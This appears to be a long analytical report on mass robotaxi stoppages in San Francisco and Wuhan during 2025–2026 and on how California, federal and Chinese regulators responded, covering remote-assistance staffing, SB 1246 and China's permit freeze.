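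An unnamed industry source gave a comparison that was more favourable to the companies. According to FintecDaily, which took the remarks from The Paper, the source said that such stops were not rare internationally and that California requires the "minimal risk" strategy for Level 4 cars. But California's rule does not require cars to stop in a traffic lane, and the comparison leaves out what triggered the Wuhan stoppage.

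### Fleet size and earthquakes

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, called the San Francisco stoppages an "operational management failure" in a Fortune report published two days after the blackout. He did not think the cars' software had failed. He thought Waymo was unable to help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as they began to have trouble.

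Waymo's later figures largely support him, although the cars' cautious software also contributed to the stoppages. Suspending the service earlier would also have helped. Complaints began more than three hours before Waymo did so, and cars sent home then could have crossed the dark junctions while staff were still answering promptly. However, an earlier suspension would have meant fewer rides on an evening when many trains were not running.

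Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University and once advised the federal road safety regulator, wanted the federal government to regulate remote operations. She told Insurance Journal that companies needed "backup remote operations" for a catastrophic failure. That would have meant more staff in San Francisco, but probably separate servers or data links in Wuhan, because extra staff cannot help a car they cannot connect to. A rule that set only a minimum number of staff would therefore not address the likely problem in Wuhan.

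Koopman and Cummings both argued that operators should meet additional permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Fleet size matters because a single fault can stop every car at once. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a 1% chance of breaking down on a given day. If the breakdowns are independent, about ten cars stop each day, and rarely more than 20. Now suppose the cars never break down individually, but each day there is a 1% chance that a shared fault stops all of them. The average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 stop on about one day in a hundred and none stop on the other days. A recovery team large enough for the first fleet would be far too small for the second when the shared fault occurs.

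The disruption also depends on where the cars stop. *Collective behavior and emergent risks*, a 2017 traffic model, treats disabled cars as obstacles that close a road only when they line up across every lane. If each lane of a stretch of road has an independent 10% chance of being blocked by a stopped car, the chance that every lane is blocked is 1% for two lanes and 0.1% for three. On a street with one lane in each direction, a single car can hold up everyone behind it.

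A later paper, *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019), modelled Manhattan and found that more than 95% of the street network would stay connected with up to about 2,500 disabled cars. The risk of the city splitting into isolated parts rose steeply as the number of disabled cars approached 13 per kilometre of lane. Waymo had only 829 cars in San Francisco's blackout area, so the model gives little reason to think they could have split the city. But an ambulance can still arrive 40 minutes late when the streets remain connected, and Waymo's cars gathered at junctions, where they caused more disruption than scattered cars would have.

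Koopman's greatest concern was an earthquake. He called the blackout "a shot across the bow" and said regulators would be "derelict" if they did not demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake. He described thousands of robotaxis blocking the road, which is more than San Francisco's fleet had in December 2025, but fleets are growing. An earthquake could also combine the problems of both cities, with a surge in requests, broken data links and damaged roads that keep recovery crews away.

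Some experts initially suspected that lost mobile service had caused the San Francisco stoppages. Wansley, a professor at Cardozo School of Law, said remote help "may be more critical to safe operation than we know", Axios reported. Waymo soon attributed the stoppages to a backlog of requests for remote help instead, but his remark also applies to that explanation, since cars stood still waiting for answers even where the connection worked.

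### Cars that block one another

Smith was struck by images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis during the blackout. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. If ten cars are stuck nose to tail and staff answer their requests for help in random order, they will answer four or five others on average before reaching the front car, and none of those can move until it does.

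Waymo's cars had blocked one another even without a blackout. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* described a video from 6 December 2025, two weeks before the blackout, of three cars blocking a dead-end street. Two appeared to have hit each other, and the third had apparently stopped when it sensed them. A second video showed a Waymo employee at the scene.

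Smith also suspected that companies were poor at sorting, assigning and reassigning requests when there were too many for their staff. Managing the queue badly could cause longer delays than the staff shortage alone. A third possibility was that the cars had rejected the advice they received. Waymo has released nothing that would let outsiders test either idea, though the SFCTA noted the company's new triage system.

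### When a cautious stop is safer

The main defence of both companies' cars is that stopping is better than making a dangerous move. Zhu Wei, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, argued this in a column for the Chinese news site Huanqiu two days after the Wuhan outage. He wrote that people would praise a driver who stopped in thick fog or at a failed traffic light to check that the way was clear, so they should not call the same behaviour a fault in a driverless car. He thought the law should hold a machine to a higher standard of care because it does not get tired or distracted, and that it should respond to every uncertainty in the safest way.

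The argument works well for one car on a slow street when the car cannot tell whether the way ahead is clear. Pulling over also carries risks, as an accident in 2023 showed. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) lists the case, in which a human driver hit a pedestrian and a driverless car then dragged the victim. The paper attributes the worsened harm to a sudden stop, but the car must have been moving when it dragged the pedestrian.

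Zhu's argument is much weaker for an expressway. His fog example also assumes that the driver moves on after checking. He described the Wuhan stoppages as brief, although some passengers reported waiting up to two hours. His comparison with an aircraft's autopilot weakens his argument, because an autopilot that detects faulty sensors switches to a reduced mode or hands control to the pilots, and the aircraft keeps flying.

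TechNode's analysts had noted that mass stops are another weak point. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr agreed, according to the South Korean newspaper ETNews. The Bamboo Works, a site that covers Chinese companies, similarly described attention shifting from vehicle safety to the safety of the whole system.

Even one car can obstruct emergency responders. Fortune (2026) reported that a Waymo car blocked ambulances during a shooting in Austin, Texas, in March 2026. Tandon and colleagues report that the attack left three people dead and 14 in hospital, and that first responders had to steer the car away by hand. They did not establish that the delay affected any victim.

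Stopping in the lane is therefore hard to defend if a car can safely pull over. If it cannot detect a safe path, it should probably stay where it is, and the company should get someone to it quickly. According to Ifeng's columnist, a draft Chinese standard would require cars to handle poor connections and failed remote assistance with their own systems.

### What researchers have measured

No 2026 preprint appears to measure how much remote assistance a fleet needs during a mass stop. Several cover related problems.

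Tandon and colleagues compiled 11 incidents from news reports, official hearings and other public records dated 2022 to 2026, and sorted them by whether perception, planning or control had failed. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped together in San Francisco's North Beach district in 2023. In another, several cars pulled over in severe weather in Austin and partly blocked roads. The sample comes from cases that attracted attention, so it cannot show how often cars stop badly or how long they stay stopped.

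The survey recommends cars that can understand gestures and spoken instructions from police and firefighters, along with better remote guidance. The first idea could have helped the San Francisco firefighters who had to move a Waymo by hand. More remote guidance would not have helped on 20 December without more people to give it.

*FleetAgent* (2026) is closer to Smith's concern about queues. Its system uses compact messages from the cars to identify those likely to need a remote operator and to explain their situation quickly. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) examines SAE's definition of remote assistance, which covers situations that the driving system "cannot manage". It argues that such situations could themselves lead to unreasonable risk. Waymo's practice is broader, because its cars may also request confirmation when they could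 manage alone.

The only detailed fault figures come from robots that are not cars. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports 30 faults on 22 of 96 robots. Computing or network problems started 19 of the faults and affected 18 robots, with a median duration of 15 minutes. Hardware problems accounted for nine faults, on six robots. These figures make shared computing and networks a plausible weak point in a fleet, but they do not show whether many robots failed at once, and a robot that stops indoors does not block traffic as a stopped car can.

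### The Fourth of July stalls

Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco again on 4 July 2026, when crowds came to see fireworks over the Golden Gate Bridge. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) reported that dozens had stopped in the gridlock after the show. Crews towed away several that had run out of battery. One resident spent two hours in traffic, and people got out of their cars to shout at the empty robotaxis.

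KQED reported that more than 30 Waymo cars got stuck in the show's only parking area and blocked it for hours. The Frisc, a local news site, described long lines of Waymos blocking cars, shuttles and Muni buses. Nobody has published a full count of the stalled cars or of those with flat batteries. The events led the mayor to call for new state rules.

Waymo blamed severe congestion, the number of travellers and unplanned road closures. It said some cars drove off once the traffic cleared, while others ran out of battery while idling. Human drivers were stuck too. KTVU's *Gridlock, fog frustrate many in San Francisco on July 4* described public questions about the city's planning and crowd control. The robotaxis made the jam worse, but the reports do not show that they started it.

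The cause therefore differed from December's. The traffic lights had power, and neither Waymo nor the press reported a backlog of confirmation requests. In both cases, one condition affected many cars in a small area, and recovery crews had to reach them through the same traffic.

The flat batteries were a problem that had not arisen in either earlier outage. A robotaxi uses power while standing still because its computers and sensors keep running. For example, a car that uses 2.5 kilowatts at rest and has 10 kilowatt-hours left will run flat in four hours. The cars that died had probably arrived with little charge, unless they stood for much longer than the two hours the resident reported. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (2026), which models robotaxi operations with San Francisco as an example, notes that operators often rely on one or a few central depots. A car far from its depot needs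 enough charge to get back, plus a reserve for waiting in a traffic jam.

The table sets out which remedies would probably have helped in each event.

| Remedy | San Francisco, December 2025 | Wuhan, March 2026 | San Francisco, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More remote staff | Yes, if already on duty | No, if the cars had lost their connection | Little, because traffic held the cars |
| Fewer confirmation requests in a blackout | Yes | No | No |
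| Backup servers and data links | Only where connections had failed | Yes, if a server or link fault was the cause | No |
| Sending cars home early | Yes | Little, as there was no known warning | Yes, before the roads filled |
| A larger battery reserve | No | No | Yes, for the cars that ran flat |

The July stalls tested Waymo's broader promises about managing major incidents, and Waymo did poorly. The fireworks had a known time and place, unlike a substation fire, so the company could have kept more cars away or charged them beforehand. The stalls did not test Waymo's main remedy for December, the update that gives cars more context on regional power cuts. That would take another large blackout, and one that began in heavy evening traffic would be a better test.

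Some cars also kept driving that night when a cautious stop would have been better. At least two drove over lit fireworks, and one caught fire, according to The Next Web, though Waymo reported no injuries. The same weekend, drivers in Atlanta filmed themselves stuck behind three Waymo cars that had frozen at a junction, but the report gives no cause.

### Later stalls in China

FintecDaily's September 2026 review of Apollo Go lists no mass stoppage after March. This is weak evidence that the problem in Wuhan was fixed, because the service there had been back for only about a month and kept to quieter suburban roads. A small fleet there might not put much load on the servers.

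In a smaller incident in Xi'an on 24 November 2026, a driverless vegetable delivery van stood at a green light for several minutes with nothing in front of it, and several buses queued behind, Ifeng reported. The operator, 菜亿箩 (Caiyiluo), said the van's sensitive cameras had probably detected an obstacle that was not there. The van could not continue until staff intervened remotely.

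## How California and federal authorities responded

California first asked formal questions about the blackout on 6 January 2026, 17 days after the cars stopped. Robert M. Mason III, an administrative law judge at the CPUC, emailed companies and other parties to ask, among other things, how the stoppages had affected first responders. He asked as part of a rulemaking, a proceeding to write rules for a whole industry, which the commission had opened in August 2025 to update its robotaxi policies. The answers could shape future rules, but the commission does not use a rulemaking to decide whether to punish a particular company.

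### Trade secrets and emergency plans

At the CPUC conference three days later, officials asked Waymo's lawyer, Jack Stoddard, how many cars had stalled and when. He declined to answer, citing trade secrets, Axios reported. Cindy Reyes of SEIU Local 1021, a union that represents gig workers, challenged the secrecy claim. The union also wanted the state to suspend companies' permits after dangerous incidents. Rideshare driver Joseph Augusto testified that he had been stuck in heavy rain behind a stalled Waymo during the outage. Another driver, Hector Castellanos, told Axios that self-driving cars should make up no more than 5% of the state's rideshare vehicles. A cap would mean fewer cars that could stall, but it would also protect the drivers' income.

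On 30 January Waymo partly reversed its position and disclosed its stoppage total, but not the detailed reports behind it.

In the city's 13 February reply, the SFMTA welcomed the disclosure and asked for the remaining information. It argued that the public should normally have access to basic facts about a stop on a public road, including where it happened and how long it lasted. City planners could use these facts to look for patterns, such as company depots too close to critical facilities. The SFMTA wanted the commission to decide early which data companies may keep secret, because ride-hailing companies had litigated similar claims for more than a decade.

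Waymo has a stronger case for withholding its request rates and staffing ratios than for withholding data on its stops. Bystanders can see where and when a car stops, although a complete list of stops would also reveal where the software performs poorly.

The city also asked the CPUC to work with the DMV on mandatory emergency planning. Each company would have to:

- write an emergency plan suited to the size of its driverless fleet and based on how the fleet had performed in real emergencies
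- consult the affected public agencies on the draft
- give local authorities the number, length and location of its stoppages on request
- test the plan with those agencies in tabletop exercises and, if asked, on the road
- update the plan as its fleet or service area grows.

Waymo opposed uniform disaster plans, and the city's proposal also let companies write their own. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether the city should see the plans, test them and have the data to judge them.

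### The supervisors' hearing

The Board of Supervisors' committee questioned Waymo on 2 March, a day after a Waymo car blocked an ambulance at the Austin shooting. Unions and gig workers rallied outside City Hall before the hearing, KQED reported. Sam Gebler, president of the San Francisco firefighters' union, said crews need clear roads in an emergency. Patrick Rabbitt, the fire department's deputy chief of operations, testified that firefighters sometimes could not reach Waymo by phone, and that even when its remote staff answered, they sometimes could not move the car.

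Supervisors pressed for firm commitments and got few. Bilal Mahmood contrasted the dispatcher's 53-minute call with the 30-second limit that state law would soon impose. Myrna Melgar said the next day that Waymo's support system was "adequate for the day-to-day" but not for a disaster. Waymo cited 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco, an important safety claim that does not address the supervisors' complaint about blocked roads.

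The supervisors could obtain testimony and embarrass the company, but they could not change its permits. Jackie Fielder had called for more local control but had not yet introduced a resolution seeking it.

### The 30-second rule

Mahmood's 30 seconds came from a law that predates the blackout. The governor approved the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) on 27 September 2024, and its emergency-response duties took effect on 1 July 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, reproduces the relevant section, which works as follows:

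1. A company keeps a free phone line open to emergency officials whenever its driverless cars are on public roads. Someone must pick up within 30 seconds.
2. The person who answers must have an overview of all the company's cars. That person must be able to immobilise a car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it.
3. Each car carries a two-way voice device. A firefighter standing next to the car must be able to reach a remote operator through it within 30 seconds.
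4. If the car has a manual override, the company gives police and firefighters access to it in an emergency and trains them to use it.
5. Officials can send an "emergency geofencing message" identifying an area that cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet.

Before the DMV renews or reinstates a permit, or approves a larger operating area, the company must certify that it complies with the phone, voice and override duties. The certification does not cover the two-minute duty.

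If the 30-second rule had applied on 20 December, dispatchers would have waited at most fifteen and a half minutes in total across their 31 calls to Waymo. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, most of it waiting.

A quick answer from Waymo would not necessarily have cleared the road. In the ambulance case, city staff evidently reached Waymo with their request, but 27 minutes later they were still asking when a field team would arrive.

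The geofencing rule has a similar limit. During the Chinatown fire, an instruction sent to the fleet within two minutes of the city's first message might have kept approaching cars away. But a car already stopped at a dark intersection, waiting for a reply from remote staff, could not have left unless the instruction also allowed it to proceed without that reply.

### The DMV's April regulations

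In April 2026, the DMV adopted regulations that implement AB 1777 and authorise driverless trucks and transit vehicles. It summarised them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Once officials declare an emergency zone, driverless cars may not enter it, and those already inside must leave. If a company's cars break this rule, the DMV may restrict or suspend the company's permit. This rule goes further than the two-minute duty, which only requires the company to send an instruction.

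The regulations also set standards for remote staff, raise the safety criteria for permits and require more data. They let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, as California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* noted.

An emergency zone suits a fire or a shooting better than a blackout across a third of the city. AB 1777 sets no maximum size for the zone, so officials might try to clear a very large area. Hundreds of cars would have to leave through junctions with dead traffic lights. If each car still requested confirmation, the order would lengthen the queue it was meant to shorten. Waymo's later software update should reduce that risk if it works in a large outage.

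State Senator Dave Cortese thought the rules did not go far enough. In *Senator Dave Cortese Responds to California DMV Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), he called for more transparency and enforceable accountability. He had held a hearing on driverless vehicles on 24 March and was promoting his bill, SB 1246.

### SB 1246, from draft to law

The bill's main purpose was to make companies respond faster when their cars block roads or emergency crews. Writing for the state's league of cities, Conklin (2026) argued in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that cities supported the bill because existing law did not require companies to send anyone to a stalled car.

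The early version of SB 1246 would have required one remote worker for every three robotaxis at all times, according to the Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 7 April. Waymo would have needed 277 remote workers for the 829 cars in San Francisco's blackout area alone, but it had about 70 on duty for its entire American fleet.

The committee's analysts found no agreement on how many cars one worker should handle. The studies they cited ranged from two to twelve. A recent experiment suggested five to seven, and that performance might suffer in a surge at nine. But the people in that experiment monitored simulated cars, whereas Waymo's agents only answer requests. Their workload depends on how often cars request help, so a fixed ratio could require far too many people on an ordinary day and still provide too few in a disaster.

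The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* made a broader version of this objection. The foundation, a free-market think tank, criticised the draft for setting arbitrary requirements rather than performance standards. It cited a 1995 federal law in support, though that law governs federal agencies and does not restrict California's legislature. It also objected to treating remote drivers and remote assistants alike, which is a sound point because the two jobs require different skills and connections.

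The Senate had passed the bill by 27 votes to 9 before an Assembly hearing on 22 June, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026). After Waymo's cars stalled again on 4 July, Mayor Daniel Lurie called for new state rules, and SB 1246 was already before the Assembly. The governor signed the final version on 30 September. It differs greatly from the April draft:

| Subject | April draft | Final law |
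|---|---|---|
| Number of remote staff | One for every three robotaxis | Enough to respond immediately to every request |
| Location of remote staff | All in the United States | Remote drivers in the United States |
| Help at the scene | Within 10 minutes | Immediate dispatch, with the DMV to set reasonable arrival times |
| Cars blocking the road | Removal within 5 minutes if drivable, or 30 if not | Penalties for blocking first responders in an emergency for more than 30 minutes |
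| Manual controls | An emergency steering wheel in every commercial car | Remote control over cars without manual controls, at an official's request |
| Data | Monthly statistics | Quarterly reports to the DMV, which publishes a summary |

Waymo says it uses no remote drivers, so under the changed location rule it could apparently keep its remote assistants in the Philippines. This reading relies on the legislature's lawyers' summary of the final law.

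The staffing duty addresses the failure of 20 December more directly than the old ratio did. A company must be able to answer all requests immediately, however many cars it runs, and it can comply by hiring more people or by reducing how often its cars request help. It must also secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions it expects. The company makes that estimate itself, so a low estimate could still leave it short of capacity.

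The staffing duty has an exception for cars that lose their mobile connection because of a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control. This exception is reasonable, but it means the duty could lapse in a major earthquake, when blocked roads would do the most harm. A failure of the company's own servers does not appear to qualify.

Another provision covers mass stoppages. In a fleetwide emergency or system failure that could endanger traffic or delay emergency crews, a company must immediately tell local authorities the location and condition of its cars. It must also send technicians, where appropriate, to cars that remote staff cannot recover. San Francisco lacked this information on 20 December, when the mayor himself was texting locations to Waymo.

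City and county lawyers can sue companies that break specified parts of the law, and any penalty goes to the local government. Moon (2026) reported the 30-minute threshold in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. Of the three cases in San Francisco's fire department records, the delayed ambulance comes closest to meeting that threshold, but the city has not published how long the Waymo car blocked its way. The records of the other two cases don't include enough detail to tell whether they met it.

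Cortese's office cited the blackout in arguing for the bill. *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* says the outage reportedly stalled about 1,500 Waymo vehicles. The Senate committee's analysts had written that over a thousand froze. Both figures are too high, and Cortese's office, like several news outlets, seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars. The error does not weaken the case for better emergency response, which also rested on other incidents. In August 2025, for example, a driverless car became stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it.

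The law does not take effect until 1 July 2028. Until then, AB 1777 and the DMV's regulations apply. Neither the 30-second rule nor the geofencing rule guarantees that a technician will come to a stalled car.

### Waymo's expansion in August

While legislators worked on SB 1246, Waymo sought permission to serve more of California. The DMV had approved the larger area on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout. Waymo asked the CPUC to approve it too on 28 January 2026, two days before it disclosed the stoppage figures.

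San Diego's public transport agency, MTS, protested against the expansion because it feared that Waymo's cars would block its buses and trolleys, and it cited the December outage as an example. It also wanted local governments to have a say and warned of harm to the taxi trade, which it regulates. Its taxicab advisory committee filed a second protest, mainly about jobs. Another 29 organisations and individuals, including disability groups, cycling organisations and chambers of commerce, supported the expansion.

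Waymo replied that neither protest identified a fault in its application. CPUC staff agreed in their letter of 14 August. The commission's rules allowed them to consider whether the application contained errors or broke an existing order, but not general policy objections. They wrote that the DMV was responsible for judging whether cars can operate safely on public roads, and that wider policy questions belonged in the rulemaking.

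Staff asked on their own initiative about disruptions and how Waymo would keep unaccompanied children out of its cars. After Waymo replied in May, they allowed a shortened protest period, received no protests, and found the reply "responsive" to their request. That finding means Waymo had answered the question, but the letter includes no test of whether Waymo's emergency measures would work in another blackout. Staff approved the expansion, effective immediately.

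The decision followed the rules, but under those rules neither agency weighed the blackout. The DMV had approved the area before the blackout, and CPUC staff did not think they had the authority to consider it afterwards. AB 1777 did not change this, because its certification requirement applies when the DMV approves an expansion, and the DMV had approved this one seven months before the law's requirements took effect.

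CPUC staff had pointed MTS to the rulemaking, but that process had made little progress on emergencies. On 4 September, Commissioner Matthew Baker issued a CPUC proposal covering the first group of issues, including airport service, new vehicle types and the public description of operating areas. It has no provisions on emergency plans or stoppage data. It leaves only one issue from that group for later, how to carry unaccompanied minors, so the city's request for early action on disaster planning had not succeeded by then. The commissioners could vote on the proposal no earlier than 8 October, and it has no legal effect unless they adopt it.

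If a future mass stoppage led the DMV to suspend a company's permit, the company's authority to carry passengers would lapse automatically, and the commission has no clear process for restoring it. Baker proposed letting staff restore it once the DMV had reinstated the permit and the company had shown that it had fixed the problem. Zoox had suggested that the commissioners themselves decide cases in which a suspension arose from "systemic issues". Baker's proposal allows staff to refer difficult cases to the commissioners but does not require them to refer every systemic failure.

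The proposal would also require more companies to publish where, when and on what types of road their cars may operate. Tesla had argued that this information contains trade secrets. Baker answered that companies could publish these basic facts without revealing the underlying technology. The city could make a similar argument for publishing the times and locations of stoppages, though the commission has not accepted it for that data.

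### The freeway order

In November the DMV used its powers over Waymo much more forcefully, for a different reason. Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another recent incident, a Waymo appeared to try to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco.

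The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on 11 November and made the order public on 17 November. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reported that the order covers Waymo's permits for both public service and driverless testing. The department called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. A DMV spokesperson told KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May. The new order will stay in place until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem.

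Waymo said that the Route 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway trips. It also paused freeway trips in its other markets to evaluate its performance (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The California suspension was the second that year of Waymo's freeway rides in the state (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

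The order was unrelated to the December blackout, when cars stopped while waiting for responses from remote staff. In November, cars had driven into places they should have avoided, and more remote staff would not have helped unless the cars had detected the closures and requested guidance.

The DMV can act quickly. It restricted Waymo's permits within six days of the Route 101 incident, without waiting for a new law or a CPUC decision. It could also limit the order to one type of road and leave the city service running. It had gone further with Cruise in 2023. It halved the company's permitted San Francisco fleet of 300 after a collision with a fire engine, then suspended its permits after a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and stopped on top of them.

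The blackout was harder to address with such an order. Construction zones are on the roads every day, so the danger continued for as long as Waymo used freeways. But most of December's stoppages ended within hours, and Waymo soon announced software changes. A more suitable restriction would have required Waymo to withdraw its cars when many traffic lights fail, or limited its fleet until it had proved that it could handle another outage. The CPUC's August letter, which gives the history of Waymo's permits, mentions no such restriction, although it is not a disciplinary record.

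### The federal response

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, can investigate vehicle defects and order recalls. For a robotaxi, a recall can be a software update. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026 to stop them from driving into freeway construction zones, according to a TechCrunch report linked by KQED. The recall did not solve the problem, because Waymo cars were in a freeway construction zone again less than five months later.

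The December stoppages fit this system less well, because a shortage of remote staff is not a defect in a car. But the cars' low threshold for requesting confirmation was part of their software, and Waymo changed it afterwards. NHTSA could in principle treat such a setting as a safety defect, but it would have to link it to an unreasonable risk of accidents, and the clearest harm in San Francisco was delay.

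Congress mainly gathered information. Waymo discussed its remote staff at a Senate hearing in early 2026, and Senator Markey obtained written answers from seven companies and called for federal oversight. In California, analysts for the state Senate Committee on Transportation cited the federal hearing when they explained why the April draft of SB 1246 would require remote staff to work in the United States.

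## How Chinese authorities responded, and how the two reactions differ

Apollo Go's service in Wuhan stopped the day after the outage, but no authority has published an order suspending it. Ifeng reported that the company's customer service confirmed the citywide suspension on 1 April. According to FintecDaily, the transport bureau official who promised a public report also said on 2 April that the authorities were pressing Baidu to fix its operations. Four weeks later, sources told Bloomberg that the service was suspended while local authorities investigated. Baidu may have paused the service voluntarily and then needed the city's consent to resume, or the city may have demanded the pause from the start.

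### The April meeting

National authorities responded on 14 April, two weeks after the outage, when officials from MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Transport held a meeting on road tests and pilot services. They told local authorities to review their own programmes in light of recent safety incidents, correct any problems and improve their emergency response, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). They also announced plans to assess the technology's maturity and safety nationally, locally and within each company.

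The official Xinhua news agency's report, *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026), does not mention Baidu, Wuhan or licences. *Regulators tighten up autonomous driving pilots* (2026), published the next day by the research firm Trivium China, gave the Wuhan outage as context for the meeting. Bloomberg's sources later made the same connection and said that the officials attending came from cities with robotaxis or pilot programmes. The timing and the reference to recent incidents leave little doubt that the meeting was connected to the outage.

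A weakness of the review was that local governments were checking programmes they had approved themselves. Neither official account of the meeting mentions a deadline or a duty to publish the findings.

### The unannounced licence freeze

On 29 April, Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles, citing unnamed people who were not authorised to speak publicly. They said companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. The sources said they did not know how long the halt would last.

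Existing services could continue, apart from Apollo Go's in Wuhan. Pony AI said it was operating normally in Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. WeRide also reported normal service, across more than 1,000 square kilometres, according to Reuters.

No official confirmation is known. The three ministries did not answer Bloomberg's faxed questions, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Pony AI said its preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were going as planned, which seemed to contradict the report, but a company can prepare for a new city before it has a licence to operate there. A halt probably did take place, because later reports said that permits had resumed, though those reports also relied on unnamed people.

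Local governments kept writing rules for driverless vehicles in the meantime. On 30 April, the day after Bloomberg's report, the Pingshan district of Shenzhen published five-year rules for tests and paid pilot services with nobody in the driver's seat. The rules appear in *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide. Its compiler prepared it with the help of language models and checked it with experts in China, but does not consider it authoritative. A week later, Chongqing's economy and information commission and two other city departments issued trial rules for testing vehicles of Level 3 and above on motorways. Both sets of rules suggest that officials expected testing to grow again, but neither shows that a city awarded a licence during the freeze.

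Chinese regulators had also stopped issuing permits for several months in late 2024, according to Bloomberg, to calm the public after Wuhan residents protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs. The earlier freeze therefore had more to do with employment than with safety. Bloomberg thought that officials in 2026 were again balancing safety and public worry about jobs against wanting Chinese companies to compete with American ones.

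### What the freeze cost Pony AI and WeRide

The freeze also applied to Pony AI and WeRide, which had no part in the Wuhan outage. Their shares each fell by around 2% on the day of Bloomberg's report, while Baidu's fell by as much as 3.9%. Pony AI had already lost about 30% of its value that year and WeRide almost 10%, so investors had concerns besides the freeze.

Neither company was making a profit, and to make one, a robotaxi company has to spread its spending on software and support staff over more cars. A hypothetical company that had planned to add 100 cars a month would have been 300 short after a three-month freeze, while most of its fixed costs stayed the same. Neither of the two companies has said how many cars it had to hold back. Both fleets still passed 1,000 cars during 2026, so the freeze evidently did not prevent growth over the full year.

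### Permits resume

By late July, some cities had begun to issue permits again, according to AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*, which relied on a Straits Times report quoting unnamed people. Momenta, a Chinese developer of self-driving systems, received one of the first permits, for trials in Shenzhen. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) also reported Momenta's permit and linked the earlier freeze to the Baidu incident.

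Robotaxis carried passengers in other Chinese cities throughout the freeze, and only some places were reported to be issuing new permits. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) therefore overstated both the freeze and its end when it reported on 23 July that China was allowing robotaxis to operate again.

Licensing was clearly active again by the autumn. On 26 October, less than seven months after the outage, the carmaker XPENG announced that its robotaxi service, YOYO, had a Level 4 permit covering all of Guangzhou, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG YOYO Secures L4 Autonomous Driving Demo Permit* (2026). It was a demonstration permit, meant to let the newcomer try out its operations and business model. No ministry is known to have announced an end to the freeze, so it remains unclear whether any cities were still refusing permits in December.

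Apollo Go's return to Wuhan was slower. Ifeng's columnist wrote that most of its cars there were still under covers in out-of-the-way car parks in early July. Bookings reopened in early August, but only in the Economic Development Zone, Caidian and Hanyang. Industry insiders quoted by FintecDaily called this a small, tentative restart. The authorities have not said who approved it, what Baidu had to prove first or what would allow the cars back into the city centre.

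The last detailed account from Wuhan dates from 5 September, when the service was still patchy. There is no evidence that it had returned to the whole city by early December.

### A standard for cars that lose contact

The Chinese rule most relevant to the Wuhan outage is in GB 44721-2026, a mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems. According to Ifeng's columnist, the version its drafters completed on 16 June requires a car's onboard system to choose a reasonable response itself when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails, and forbids it to leave the problem to remote staff.

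MIIT had a national committee start work on the standard in 2025, well before the Wuhan outage, according to the Economic Information Daily's (经济参考报) *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology closes consultation on safety requirements* (2026) records that the ministry published a draft on 12 February 2026 and took comments until 13 April. The outage happened with 13 days left for comments. If the AI-generated summary attached to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) is accurate, the planned start date was already 1 July 2027 in February and did not change after the outage.

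The Wuhan outage may still have influenced the wording. LexisNexis' *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) lists 18 revisions in the June version, including new technical requirements for Level 4, but it is probably comparing that version with the voluntary 2024 standard it replaces. One of the listed revisions is a change of title to emphasise safety, and the February draft already had the new title. The list therefore cannot show what the drafters added after 31 March.

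The national standards authorities issued the standard on 30 July, after a second comment period of only a week. Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that MIIT announced it on 4 August and confirms that it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It covers passenger and goods vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, but not automated parking. TechNode reported that the final text, now public, includes requirements on remote assistance. Press summaries do not repeat the June wording about lost communications, but it probably survived in some form.

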